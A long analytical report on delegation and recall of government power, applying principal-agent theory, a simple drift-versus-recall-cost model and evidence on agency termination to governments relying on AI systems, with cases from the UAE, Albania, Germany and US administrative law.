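# When Delegating Government Decisions to AI Becomes Irreversible

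## What separates delegation from abdication

In a representative democracy, voters give power to legislators, who pass much of it on to bodies run by unelected officials. Central banks set interest rates, medicines regulators decide which drugs pharmacies may sell, and constitutional courts strike down laws that large majorities voted for. Political scientists call this delegation. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define it as a formal act of public law that transfers policymaking from elected politicians, and from the offices they manage directly, to an institution outside their direct management.

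Governments have begun to give work of this kind to AI systems that draft, recommend and, in some plans, decide. The 2002 definition fits these cases badly in one respect. A legislature has to pass a law to create a regulator, but a ministry can come to depend on a model through a purchase order, with no public act to repeal later. Here, delegation therefore means any arrangement in which the holder of a public power lets someone or something else exercise it, with or without a statute.

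### Principals, agents and trustees

The terms *principal* and *agent* come from economics. A principal gives a power away and may want it back, and an agent exercises it. When a city council pays a company to run its parking enforcement, the council is the principal and the company is the agent.

Agents develop their own interests, including, as Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out, an interest in good policy as they understand it. Their decisions can then *drift*, or move away from what the principal wants, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose a city sets up a taxi-licensing office to keep unsafe cars off the road. Ten years later, the office refuses most new drivers, mainly because existing drivers complain about competition.

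*Recall* means taking the power back, by ending the delegation, shrinking it or tightening control over it. A council can recall all of its power over parking by cancelling the contract, or part of it by requiring its own approval for every tow. The *fallback* is how the work would get done without the agent, for example by wardens on the city payroll or by a rival company. The *recall cost* is whatever the council loses in the change, such as weeks of uncollected fines, the effort of training new staff and perhaps a penalty for breaking the contract.

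Different people can hold *formal authority*, the legal right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over the outcome. For example, a mayor who signs two hundred building permits in an afternoon, each exactly as the planning office drafted it, has formal authority over the permits, but the planning office has most of the real authority.

Some principals deliberately put an agent almost beyond their control. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone calls such an agent a *trustee*. A constitutional court is the usual example, because a parliament would gain little from a court it could overrule whenever it lost a case. The same body can be a trustee for one task and an ordinary agent for another. When the European Court of Justice interprets the founding treaty, its rulings bind the governments that created it, and those governments have few formal ways to respond. When it interprets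 an ordinary EU regulation, the EU's legislators can correct the ruling by amending the regulation, and Thatcher and Stone Sweet report that legislators watch for rulings to correct.

### The zone of discretion

How much freedom does an agent have? Thatcher and Stone Sweet answer with a subtraction. The *zone of discretion* consists of

powers granted to the agent − instruments of control that the principal keeps,

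where the instruments include anything the principal can use to constrain the agent's decisions or to reverse them. Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so the minus sign is a figure of speech. It is still useful, because it keeps apart two things that people tend to run together, how much an agent may do and how loosely the principal holds it.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, has a large grant of power because it can write rules that bind millions of employers. *Abdication or Delegation?* by Mathew McCubbins describes several of the many controls on that power. Under the original arrangement, a separate institute had to identify a hazard before the agency could write a rule about it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to give notice of proposals, take public comments, and tie their decisions to the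 evidence. Congress can later pass a law overturning a rule or refuse to fund it. Together, these controls leave the agency with fairly modest discretion.

A central bank may hold fewer powers, perhaps little more than setting one interest rate, but its zone of discretion is much wider because the government has given up most of its controls over the bank. If a finance minister could reverse a rate rise in the month before an election, nobody would believe the promise of low inflation that the bank exists to keep. The government usually keeps the power to choose the governors, word the bank's mandate, and change the law. Thatcher and Stone Sweet generalise from such cases that the more a principal wants to bind itself and its successors to a policy, the more power it delegates and the weaker the controls it keeps for use after the fact.

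The second term of the subtraction counts only controls "available for use", which can mean available in law or usable in practice. A legislature may have an undoubted right to shut an agency down but no idea how to manage without it. The agent's zone is then small on paper but may be enormous in practice, and the dispute over the word "abdication" is largely about this gap.

### The dispute over abdication

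Theodore Lowi accused Congress of abdication in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). In his account, Congress spent about half a century creating federal agencies, from railroad regulation in the late 1880s to the labour and securities boards of the New Deal. Other critics of delegation add that the statutes grew steadily vaguer. Congress faced public demands to do something about unsafe food or drugs, could not agree on what, and passed the problem to a new agency. The agency then settled policy by bargaining with organised interests and the few members of Congress who cared about the subject, so Congress as a whole kept its constitutional position but lost control of policy. A programme that governs itself in this way becomes, in a passage McCubbins quotes, "a structure of power with impressive capacities to resist central political control".

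*The Logic of Delegation* (Kiewiet and McCubbins, 1991) argues that whether delegation works depends on how well a legislature delegates, and very little on how much authority it hands over. By the 1980s, the conventional wisdom about Congress was roughly that delegation eventually leads to complete abdication, but the book argues that political scientists had been measuring the wrong thing. A legislature can choose agents who share its aims, define the job carefully, require reports, and give another body the power to block the agent's actions. It can do all of this without understanding the agent's work in detail.

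Their test case was the federal budget. In 1921 Congress gave the president the job of proposing each year's budget and created a Bureau of the Budget to help. The bureau later acquired the right to clear agencies' funding requests and prepared testimony before Congress saw them. Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book, summarises the argument that Congress had not surrendered control. The Republican majority of 1921 wanted austerity after the debts of the First World War and distrusted a civil service full of Democratic appointees, so a bureau that cut spending requests was doing what the majority wanted. The bureau also could not isolate Congress from the departments, because a department head who disliked a cut could appeal straight to a subcommittee, and Congress could order any agency to hand over information.

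This is a persuasive account of the budget, but one of its best points weakens it as a general defence of delegation. McCubbins argues that officials stay within limits because they know Congress can curtail their programmes or end their careers, so Congress seldom has to act. When a legislature has left an agent alone for twenty years, however, an observer cannot tell from that fact whether the agent has stayed within limits or the legislature has lost the ability to intervene. The difference becomes visible only when the legislature wants something different and tries to get it.

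The threat of recall also works only on an agent with something to lose, such as a bureau chief with a career and a budget. An AI system has neither in the ordinary sense, so any deterrent effect must come through the people who run it or the company that sells it.

From here on, *abdication* means a delegation that the principal can no longer recall in practice, whatever the law says. This differs from Lowi's view that a vague and sweeping statute was already close to abdication. Under this definition, a sweeping delegation that a legislature could end next month is not abdication, but a narrow one may be if nobody can do the work any other way. The term does not imply criticism, since some powers may be better off out of the principal's reach, as a principal assumes when it creates a trustee.

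Abdication is a matter of degree. One government might be able to take back a power within a week, another might need a budget cycle, and a third might need ten years to train people for a profession that no longer exists. There is no natural boundary between delegation and abdication along that range. Thatcher and Stone Sweet acknowledge the same problem with their own scale, since nobody has worked out exactly when an agent becomes a trustee.

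### What recall needs

The conditions for taking back a delegated power are scattered across the research on delegation. This report groups them under four headings for convenience, and no author cited here proposes the grouping in this form.

1. A legal right to revoke. Somebody must have the power to end or narrow the delegation, and the courts must honour it. Congress for many years wrote into its statutes a right for one or both chambers to veto an agency's proposals. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court found such vetoes unconstitutional. Congress went on using them, as McCubbins notes, but the method that is certain to stand up in court is a new law, which the president can veto.

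2. Knowledge that something is wrong. McCubbins, with Thomas Schwartz, distinguished two ways of getting it. In "police patrol" oversight legislators go looking for trouble, and in "fire alarm" oversight they wait for the people affected to complain. Legislators prefer alarms, which cost them little and bring them only trouble that voters care about. But an alarm needs somebody who notices the harm and can trace it to its source. A trade association that loses a ruling will do both. A person whose benefit claim fails may not know that a model had any part in it.

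3. A workable fallback. Students of Congress have had little cause to worry about this one, since a legislature that abolishes a bureau can usually hire its staff, or people much like them, to work somewhere else. When software has done the work for years, those people may have retired or never have learned it.

4. A coalition willing to act. In the United States a law to rein in an agency needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or larger majorities without it. An agency can therefore keep a policy that most of Congress dislikes, so long as it pleases a single "veto player", meaning any party able to block legislation. Four hundred unhappy members of the House can do nothing by themselves.

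Recall requires all four parts, though a determined government can sometimes supply a missing one with money and time. If it has no fallback but could build one in two years, recall is two years away, and the recall cost is the cost of those two years. The parts also overlap. For instance, the legal right determines whose consent recall requires, and therefore how large the coalition has to be.

### Three ways to give a decision to an AI system

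An AI system may advise an official who then decides, prepare a decision that an official signs, or decide with no person reviewing the result. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, has the most ambitious official plan for using AI in these ways. A small group of rulers and ministers delegates the authority there, so the coalition needed to take it back is unusually easy to assemble.

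In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". It does not specify the unit for measuring half. Under the framework, the government will judge ministers and directors general over those two years by their ability to adopt the technology and how quickly they do so, which gives the people best placed to notice a fault some reason not to report it.

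Advice is the best documented form so far. In September the UAE Cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes it as 32 specialised advisers that analyse policies and draft laws, estimate their effects and make recommendations to ministers. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its own decisions with the support of agentic AI. This comes close to an official signing what a machine has prepared, though the announcement doesn't specify how much of a decision the software would write. Whether the signature is a meaningful check depends on how officials behave when they receive finished work from a system.

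Letting AI make decisions without human review is still mostly an aim. The government launched its first four agents in May, and judging by the descriptions in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, they mainly help staff. One supports procurement teams, one speeds up tax audits, and one finds information for employees who deal with the public. Only the fourth, which manages IT services and assists technicians, sounds as if it might act unattended. Officials have since stressed human control. The wire story *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" from Huda Al Hashimi, a project official, and Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports plans for a "control tower" to track the agents' decisions.

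The programme was still being set up in late November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the Cabinet had just approved the overall strategy, seven months after the announcement, and endorsed the launch of a shared platform called FedAI. Two days later the government named the first 17 partners to join the platform. The targets include training 80,000 federal employees and cutting the time government operations take by at least half. The deadline has become vague. Two years from the April 2026 announcement is April 2028, but in October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, still placed the target in "the coming two years", according to Khalil (2026), in *عمر العلماء*.

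Some routine decisions elsewhere are also made without human review. Since 2017, German law has let tax offices issue assessments entirely by machine when nothing in the file calls for an official. Such systems need not involve AI in the current sense, but they cast some doubt on the idea that the three forms are three steps towards abdication. A taxpayer can object to a German assessment, and an official can then take up the file. A ministry that can no longer analyse a bill without its AI advisers might find it much harder to stop relying on them, even though they only give advice.

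Albania appears to have gone furthest, but more than a year after Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system as a minister, the system awards no contracts, by the government's own account. In September 2025 Rama gave the system, Diella, which has a human avatar, responsibility for public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The New Model of Centralised Procurement"), a government publication, reports that in November 2026 he presented a new procurement system in which technology would support every stage but people would still make the decisions. Rama said that work on building the new system was about to begin and that Diella was still being prepared for its role. The start date is uncertain. In Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from September,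 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed for autumn of the following year, while an October headline, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), had the use of AI starting "within autumn". Rama's remarks fit the later date better.

Diella has the title of minister but currently makes no procurement decisions. Rama wants it to assemble each bidder's file from more than 40 public registers and to supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. An official would still choose the winner, but whoever writes the specifications and scores the bids has often largely determined the result. If the system works as Rama describes, a good part of the real authority over Albanian contracts could pass to Diella while officials keep the formal authority.

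## Why governments give power away, and what each reason implies for recall

From the start, a government that delegates power has to set up the agent, pay people to watch it, and accept some decisions it would not have made itself. Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four benefits that can outweigh these burdens. The agent may know more than the government about a technical subject. It may save the government time by handling particular cases while the government sets the general terms. It may make the government's promises believable, or take the blame for a policy that voters dislike.

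A single delegation can serve several of these purposes, and the politicians who vote for it don't have to agree on which. But the purposes differ in what they imply for recall. A legislature that wants expert help can keep the power to dismiss the expert without losing anything, but a government that wants investors to believe its promises gains very little from an agent it can dismiss as soon as a promise becomes inconvenient.

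### Expertise and saved time

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare a legislature to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Congress can write the details of a policy itself, which takes up members' time and invites them to trade favours, or it can let an agency fill them in, which brings in specialists but gives up some control. In their account, Congress delegates until the drawbacks of delegating more would outweigh those of writing the remaining details itself.

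Airline safety is an easy case for delegation. The subject is technical, nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and politicians get no credit for safe flights. Tax is technical too, but members of Congress can reward an industry with an exemption, so they write tax law themselves in great detail.

Epstein and O'Halloran checked their account against 257 important American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. On average, 28% of a law's major provisions gave discretion to the executive, and each law contained a little over four of the fourteen kinds of constraint they looked for. More than half of the laws required reports, and half set time limits. This is decent evidence against the claim that Congress hands over power unconditionally, although counting the constraints written into laws cannot show whether Congress ever used them.

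A principal that delegates for expertise or to save time should keep strong recall. Being able to change doctors doesn't make a doctor's advice any worse. Thatcher and Stone Sweet likewise expect strong controls after the fact wherever a principal wants to keep choosing among policies as a problem develops. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise alone cannot justify putting an agency beyond politicians' control, because the experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to someone voters can remove.

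### How much drift to tolerate

A simplified version of the kind of model Epstein and O'Halloran use shows the trade-off between knowledge and control, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

A legislature chooses a policy *p*, and the outcome is *p* plus a shock that the legislature cannot foresee. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, and its loss is the square of the distance from 0, so a miss of 6 is four times as bad as a miss of 3. Without information about the shock, the best it can do is set *p* to 0, which gives an average loss of 10²/3, or about 33.3.

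An agent who sees the shock before choosing can cancel it out exactly. But the agent has a bias *b*, meaning that it prefers an outcome of *b* to an outcome of 0, so it will always steer the outcome to *b*. This gives the legislature a loss of *b*². The legislature gains from delegating as long as *b*² is less than 33.3, which means a bias below about 5.8. It can therefore gain even if the agent always misses the legislature's target by more than half of the largest possible shock.

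Epstein and O'Halloran's account has no separate term for the cost of taking a power back, but adding one is easy. Suppose the agent's bias was small at the start and has since grown. If the legislature recalls the power, it returns to uninformed policy, with its average loss of 33.3, and also pays a recall cost *s*. Recall pays only if

*b*² > 33.3 + *s*.

| Recall cost *s* | Average loss after recall, including *s* | Largest drift worth tolerating |
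|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 63.3 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 133.3 | 11.5 |

In the bottom row, the legislature accepts outcomes further from its target than the worst that uninformed policy could have produced. This is sensible, given what it would lose by leaving.

The same arithmetic shows why easy recall matters before a legislature has delegated anything. Suppose a new agent's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 9, and only a trial will reveal which. If the legislature can never take the power back, its average loss is (0 + 81)/2, or 40.5. That is more than the 33.3 it loses without delegating, so it should not delegate. If recall adds no loss, the legislature can keep a good agent and dismiss a bad one, and its average loss after the trial is (0 + 33.3)/2, or 16.7. If recall adds a loss of more than 33.3, the trial is not worth running.

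Among other simplifications, the model counts the recall cost every year, like the losses, although a government mostly pays it once. A cost of 100 spread over ten years adds only 10 a year, which lowers the tolerated drift from 11.5 to 6.6. A minister who expects to leave office next year may still count the full 100, because the disruption would come during that minister's term and most of the benefit after it.

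The model also assumes that the legislature knows *b*. An agent that is right on average can still be unreliable. If its outcomes scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 6, the average loss is 36, slightly worse than the 33.3 expected with no informed agent. The model holds that fallback loss fixed, but in practice it depends on who is still available to do the work. The model also treats the legislature as a single decision-maker that needs no coalition. Finally, it keeps the legislature's target fixed, which leaves out the problem behind the third reason for delegating, that a government knows its own wishes will change.

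### When easy recall defeats the purpose

Suppose a government wants private firms to build power stations. It promises them fair prices and means it. But once the stations are built, the firms cannot move them, and the government can win votes by forcing prices down. Firms that foresee this won't build. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy when it is time to carry it out.

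Gilardi (2007) points out in *The Same, But Different* that delegating to an independent regulator can solve the problem, but only by reversing two ordinary rules. Normally a principal picks an agent that shares its aims, and closely watches any agent it cannot trust. Here the government needs an agent that does not share its temptations, and must then give up the means of correcting it. Gilardi quotes Moser, who studied central banks, as writing that the benefits of their independence depend on "some costs of withdrawing the independence".

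In the model, if breaking the promise would be worth 30 to the government, the recall cost *s* has to exceed 30. But that cost applies whatever the reason for recall, so it also protects an agent that has gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the promise. The government must now tolerate drift of up to about 8.0, when it would otherwise have recalled the agent at 5.8.

This is why Majone treats some agents as trustees. In a passage that Thatcher and Stone Sweet quote, he writes that "a trustee is an agent and something more". He argues that when principals have transferred a power more or less completely and permanently, the usual analysis of how they control its holder becomes much less relevant. A change of government should make little difference to what a trustee decides.

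Concern for its reputation may keep a trustee faithful when the principal cannot. Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, gives the example of European drug approval. From 1975 a company with approval in one member state could ask others to recognise it, but national regulators objected to one another's approvals almost routinely, and decisions ran well past their deadlines. In 1993 the European Community created a central medicines agency. The members of its scientific committees represent national authorities and serve renewable three-year terms, which might have kept them obedient. According to Majone, they became more independent because they had an international scientific reputation to build.

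Tucker relies on a similar motive. In an article for the Cato Institute, he complains that economists have tended to assume somebody will stick to a rule without explaining why. His own explanation is the desire for esteem. Officials who care more about their standing with the public and fellow professionals than about short-term popularity or their next job have a reason to deliver the mandate, as long as other people can see whether they have done so.

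Tucker would therefore let a legislature insulate an agency from everyday politics only under fairly strict conditions:

- A credible promise must be worth having, and its purpose must already enjoy wide support across the political community.
- The legislature must set a goal that outsiders can monitor, since a vague promise commits nobody to anything.
- The agency must not make big choices about basic values or about who gets what.
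- Legislators must understand the arrangement well enough to explain it to voters. Tucker expects that they could explain why low inflation is good, but doubts that they could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate" on which most formulas for setting interest rates depend.

Central banks, Tucker's main example, pass these tests, though not easily, because surprise inflation can move wealth between generations, as he observes. He also lets the elected assembly rescind the mandate, so the independent agency he describes does not hold its power permanently. Whether a permanent transfer of power would be legitimate is a separate question.

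Commitment does not explain everything about independent agencies. Gilardi found that central banks in Western Europe were more independent in countries where many parties could block a change in the law. That fits the commitment explanation, which holds that independence is worthless if a government can easily withdraw it. But regulators were less independent in those countries. Perhaps a law that is already hard to change makes a regulator's independence less necessary, but Gilardi presents the contrast as a puzzle that existing theories have not solved.

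The US Congress recently lost one of its main ways of making such promises. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets the decision as part of an effort to put power where the public can see who is responsible for it. The ruling makes recall easier for the president, which makes the agencies less useful to a Congress that wanted to bind future presidents.

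### Blame, and the reason not to look

The fourth benefit of delegation goes to politicians personally. David Schoenbrod, a long-standing critic of delegation, argues that it lets Congress stay silent about what a regulation will cost and who will pay. Peter Aranson, Ernest Gellhorn and Glen Robinson add that Congress will delegate to an agency rather than write a detailed statute when the agency would take more of the blame than of the credit. Epstein and O'Halloran, who report both arguments, reply that members of Congress cannot safely neglect an agency, because it may start serving somebody else's voters if left alone. Their reply is convincing for policies that members want to influence, but weaker for those they would rather not discuss.

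Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) opens with a case that combines several motives. By the late 1980s many members of Congress wanted to close some military bases, but few wanted to lose the one at home. A requirement for environmental studies that Congress imposed in 1976 had stopped closures for a dozen years. In 1988 Congress created a twelve-member commission to list bases for closure. The defence secretary had to accept or reject the whole list, and Congress then had forty-five working days to pass a resolution against it, which the president could veto. Neither the secretary nor Congress could remove individual bases from the list. The commission proposed closing 86 bases and changing the role of 54 more, and a motion to stop it failed overwhelmingly in the House. Congress used nearly the same procedure for three further rounds.

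The base-closure commission supplied expertise and a commitment not to bargain over individual bases. It also helped members of Congress avoid blame. Congress kept a right of recall over each list, but the bases would close if it did nothing, so a member could oppose a closure at home while the list went through anyway. In this case the public probably also benefited, with estimated savings of $5.6 billion a year.

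If politicians delegate only to avoid blame, the public gains nothing from the agent's independence and should want strong recall. The politicians have an interest in weak recall, because a minister who admits being able to overrule an agency becomes responsible for its decisions. Ministers also have a reason not to look closely at the agency's work, since anyone who knows of a fault will come under pressure to fix it. Better information may therefore not help much. Caputo suggests that congressional staff could use AI to ask questions in ordinary language about the enormous records behind new regulations, but concedes that no such tool can compel legislators to oversee agencies they would rather blame.

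### The four reasons when the agent is an AI system

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to Caputo. The agencies presumably adopted most of these to gain expertise or save time, so they ought to be able to stop using them. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, warned in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016) that "cyberdelegation", his word for relying on computer programs to make government decisions, would be hard to undo. He argued that the infrastructure is expensive to replace and that people get used to deciding in a particular way.

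Drug approval is one of Cuéllar's examples. An expert system may begin by helping the agency's scientists and later replace them, after which the agency will pay heavily to recover the lost expertise. In the inequality, *s* rises and the fallback gets worse. The agency should then tolerate more drift than before, even if the system has not changed. Cuéllar was making a forecast in 2016, and evidence is needed to show how often it comes true.

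Cuéllar also thought that agencies would struggle to specify what they wanted from a program. Officials may agree that economic sanctions should change a foreign government's behaviour but disagree about the political trade-offs of imposing them. A program's method of analysis will settle those trade-offs, whether or not any official has noticed them. This gives the system an unintended bias *b* and makes *b* difficult to measure.

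If a government delegates to an AI system to make a promise credible, the promise is only as good as the obstacles to changing the system. An AI system needs no reappointment, and a fixed system given the same facts should decide much the same way before and after an election. But its owner can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or install a new version, perhaps in an afternoon and without telling anyone. The obstacles therefore have to come from outside the system, for example from a statute or from an independent body with sole control over updates. The system also lacks the motive Tucker describes, because it has no reputation or career to protect.

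The owner could try to make retraining impossible. This would resemble the gold standard, which Tucker considers unworkable in a full democracy because it brings swings in jobs and economic activity. A system that can't be retrained can also become wrong as the world changes. Caputo's example is a system trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may misjudge claims involving long COVID.

Abolishing a central bank and bending its decisions are both difficult, often for the same legal reasons. An AI system can be very hard to recall, because a ministry may be unable to function without it, even though a supplier or a few officials can easily alter its behaviour. The government then gives up flexibility without securing a commitment. Caputo's proposed "material-model-change trigger" would narrow the gap by requiring the agency to go through a legal process before making an update that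 amounted to changing the rule the system applies. That would make retraining slower and more visible, but the commitment would lie in the procedure and in the courts' willingness to enforce it.

Cuéllar expected cyberdelegation to spread responsibility between an agency's leaders and whoever, or whatever, designed the software. Voters might still blame the minister who bought it, but American courts have made it easier for officials to avoid blame by generally declining to examine how they actually reached a decision. That practice goes back to *Morgan v. United States*. In The Regulatory Review's *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, Cuéllar suggests relaxing it, so that named officials would have to show they had recognised the risks of relying on analysis they could not fully understand. He would also have courts check that an agency's stated reasons match the method it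 used. He admits that these changes would raise awkward questions about how much a litigant could demand to see.

### Whether American law stands in the way

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that the *nondelegation doctrine* mostly does not prevent agencies from delegating decisions to machine-learning systems. Under this doctrine, Congress may give an agency power to make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise, and the paper argues that a principle this precise must also pass.

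Coglianese and Lehr expect a second objection, that the Supreme Court has condemned handing lawmaking power to private companies. They answer that companies are a problem because they are self-interested, whereas an algorithm has no interests and is designed to meet the goal that officials specify. Officials can also reject its output, change its specifications or "pull the plug". They compare such a system to a thermometer that food regulators use in deciding how cold to keep fish. They also cite a case in which a court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private firm's measurements of radio markets, because the commission still decided which station mergers served the public interest.

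The thermometer comparison is weaker than it looks. Two people who disagree about how to store fish can accept the same reading and still disagree, but a system that chooses the rule has settled part of their dispute. Coglianese and Lehr limit the comparison to systems for which officials have supplied both the possible rules and the objective. But an agency today may buy a general-purpose model that a company has trained for its own purposes, and then instruct it in ordinary language. Its officials then specify much less than Coglianese and Lehr's argument requires, and the supplier's self-interest can again influence decisions. Caputo counts suppliers' leverage over agencies among the main risks of using AI in administration.

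The argument also depends on recall. Coglianese and Lehr defend an administrator's use of algorithms partly by arguing that administrators who rely on subordinates never "completely or irrevocably" give up the final decision, since they can override them. They acknowledge that when a system works at high speed, officials may be unable to intervene in time and could only disable or modify it afterwards. Recall is also difficult for an agency that has lost the staff to do the work another way. It can still shut the system off but may not dare to, so its use of the system could be lawful and still be an abdication.

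The law has changed since Coglianese and Lehr's 2017 article, though not decisively against them. They warned that courts might defer less to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright*. But in 2025 it declined to revive a strict nondelegation doctrine. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese went further, arguing that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than the existing system does.

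Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons for delegating to AI from the law of human agencies. Congress and the courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do and may have different goals. Caputo concludes that a delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, and that people should keep some decisions largely for themselves, such as where to set critical thresholds for AI risk. When overseers cannot judge the substance of a decision, they can still require reasons and a record, and let the people affected comment. He also defends relying on others' competence, because a Congress that tried to do every agency's job would stop being a representative legislature.

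Caputo calls these lessons preliminary, and the one about giving reasons is hard to apply to AI. Courts require an agency to give its true reasons for a decision, and reject plausible ones that it made up afterwards. In his 2026 article, Caputo accepts that the reasons for an advanced AI system's decision exist, if anywhere, in internal patterns that people cannot yet interpret. The system may produce a fluent explanation that does not describe what led to the decision. He would therefore have courts ask whether the agency tested and monitored the system properly. This is more practical, but a rejected claimant may learn little from it about the claim.

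Procedures also accumulate. Caputo notes that changing one number in an American air-quality standard recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Even good procedures mostly correct decisions one at a time. A court can send a faulty rule back to the agency, but an agency with no other way to do the work will give the rule back to the same system.

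## How often delegated power has been taken back

Government agencies are sometimes abolished, although American political scientists long took it almost for granted that an agency, once created, lasts forever. If Congress could never get rid of a bureau, there would be little reason to expect a ministry to get rid of an AI system. But the best count of abolished agencies is weaker evidence than it first appears that governments can take back delegated power.

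### Why two counts of abolished agencies disagree

Herbert Kaufman tested the axiom in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). According to *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 of 421, or about 6%, had ended. He concluded that agencies are not immortal but are generally durable.

Lewis made his own count and got a very different answer. Using the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished bodies, he identified 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's article prints it as 62%. The agencies had existed for a combined total of about 6,550 years, so about 4% of them ended in an average year. At that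 rate, half of any group of new agencies would be gone in about eighteen years.

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman drew his sample. He counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, which overstates how long agencies last because it misses any that were created and abolished between those years. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be abolished than free-standing ones. Lewis's sample may understate how long agencies last, because it contains only postwar agencies. Older agencies were more likely to be established by statute, and agencies established by statute last longer.

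Lewis also defines an ending broadly, counting both agencies that disappeared with all their functions and those that changed their name, location and functions but kept much of their staff and some of their work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do what remained of the commission's job. The National Biological Service lost its independence at about the same time, but most of its people and functions moved to the Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines is a rarer case, since most of its functions ended with it.

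Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an authority it has created by law. His 59% figure therefore measures how often the government replaced or reorganised an agent, and it took the power back for good much less often. The figure is still useful evidence about recall because it suggests that Congress usually had a fallback.

Elections explain many of the terminations. An agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and it more than tripled (a 236% increase, by Lewis's estimate) when unified control passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action. By that measure, an AI system bought by contract should be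 relatively easy to end, at least in law.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, find that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after it starts. They argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency works before they take a step that is hard to undo. They also find fewer terminations when deficits are high. Closing an agency costs money, which a government in deficit is less able to pay, even if it has more reason to make cuts.

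### When politicians attack independent bodies

Most of Lewis's agencies were never meant to be out of politicians' reach. Bodies that were meant to be have a different record, which *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) assembles from a special issue of the journal *Governance*. The contributors looked at bodies whose own creators had attacked them. A challenge counted as an attack if it was public and sustained, was directed at the body's legitimacy and not only at particular decisions, and came from officials with some power to override or abolish the body. A reversal, or "de-delegation", meant taking back delegated power through a formal change in the rules.

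The issue covers human rights courts, the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Central Bank, Latin American central banks, European regulators, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. Thatcher and colleagues chose these bodies partly because their decisions had already drawn severe criticism, which made them "most likely" cases for reversal. If politicians seldom take power back from such bodies, they presumably do so even less often when there is little criticism.

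| Body | What politicians did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators in Europe's five largest countries | Moved some powers back to ministries, especially over prices | They abolished no regulator outright, and often dropped, time-limited or undid the changes |
| Central banks in Latin America | Reduced some banks' independence, mostly by making them finance deficits | Most cuts were small, and many banks became more independent |
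| International human rights courts | Denounced the courts and threatened to leave, and in some cases withdrew | Governments dropped or soon reversed most plans to cut the courts' powers |
| European Central Bank | Questioned its legitimacy, including in national parliaments | Its role grew well beyond setting interest rates |
| Basel Committee | Objected that its standards could hurt national banks | No government tried to reverse the delegation, though some did not comply |
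| WTO | The United States campaigned against its appeals court | The court stopped working, with no formal change to its powers |

Attacks on these bodies were common, but lasting reversals were rare. Thatcher and colleagues give several reasons. When politicians looked at the alternatives, they often found that they still needed what the bodies provided. The rules for changing the bodies' powers could also require more agreement than politicians could get. Other central bankers and many economists defended central banks, and EU legislation and the European Commission blocked or undid some governments' attempts to weaken national regulators.

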